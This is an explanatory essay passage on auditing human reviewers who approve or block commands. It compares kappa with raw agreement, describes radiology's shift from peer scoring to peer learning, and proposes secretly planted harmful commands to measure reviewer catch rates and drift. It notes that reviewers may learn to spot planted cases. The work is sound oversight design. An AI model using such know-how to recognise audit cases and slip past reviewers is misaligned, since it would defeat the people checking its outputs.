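The reviewers would appear to have improved if judged by raw agreement, but to have become much worse if judged by kappa. When nearly every command is harmless, almost all the agreement could be due to chance, so a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa.

The low kappa in the radiology study has a different explanation. The researchers had picked cases in which someone had reported a discrepancy, and the radiologists' answers varied widely. The shop can use kappa to compare periods if reviewers judge the same cases each time. It should also publish the counts behind each kappa, because two reviewers who became careless in the same way would still agree with each other.

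### From scores to stories

Many radiologists have stopped using scores. *Practical Suggestions on How to Move From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (Donnelly, Larson and colleagues, 2018) reports that meetings about errors often turned into arguments about the score, with little discussion of how to prevent the next mistake. It recommends labeling a case a "great call" or a "learning opportunity" and describing what happened in words. Colleagues submit instructive cases as they find them, since random checks rarely catch the serious errors.

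Larson, Broder and colleagues (2020), in *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, conclude that nearly 20 years of scoring had not produced a valid measure of performance. In RSNA's *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (2018), Broder, a radiologist, said that people "go through the motions of scoring" without giving honest feedback. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Peer Learning Guide 2025* (2026) sets out best practices for peer learning. But the American College of Radiology plans to replace RADPEER with a programme that combines scoring with peer learning.

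A description such as "missed a small fracture behind the heart" is more useful for teaching than a score of 3b. But descriptions can't show drift, because colleagues choose which cases to submit. In *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*, Donnelly and colleagues say that reports of errors increased after departments switched from scores to descriptions. This probably means that people became more willing to report errors, but it could also mean that there were more errors to report. Donnelly and colleagues accept that they can no longer compare error rates between radiologists, and argue that the old rates were too inaccurate to be worth comparing.

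Planted cases avoid RADPEER's main weakness because the shop decides the right answer beforehand instead of relying on whichever colleague reviews the case. They can't replace the descriptions, because the shop still can't tell from a missed case why the reviewer missed it.

### Objections to planted cases

Reviewers may recognise a planted case. Most of Anthropic's testers didn't, since they approved it, but each of them saw only one. A reviewer who sees one every day may learn what they look like, and her catch rate would then rise even if her real work didn't improve. Realistic cases reduce this risk, and the shop could make them by changing the names and dates in commands that its second reviewers found harmful.

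Planted cases can also change the behaviour they measure. If 1% of real prompts are harmful and the shop plants harmful commands in another 1%, reviewers see about twice as many harmful commands. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short period of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets even after they became rare again. This may improve safety, but the measured catch rate would no longer apply if the shop stopped planting cases. To measure drift, the shop should plant cases at a constant, low rate and delay the feedback.

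Trust is a more serious problem. Reviewers may resent secret tests, especially if a bad result could get them fired. Donnelly and colleagues found that it is hard to both judge colleagues and learn from them, because people become defensive. The shop could tell reviewers that it plants cases without saying when, and report results for the whole team. It would lose little by doing so, because individual results take a long time to collect. If one of the 100 prompts a reviewer sees each day is a planted harmful command, that reviewer needs 106 working days, or about five months, to complete one period. A team of 20 needs less than six days.

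Reviewers need only about 14 minutes in total to judge 106 planted cases at eight seconds each. Most of the work is writing the cases, having someone confirm the right answers and making sure that an approved command never runs. The record must also mark each planted case in a field that reviewers can't see. Otherwise, a reward model might later learn from a dangerous command that a tired reviewer approved.
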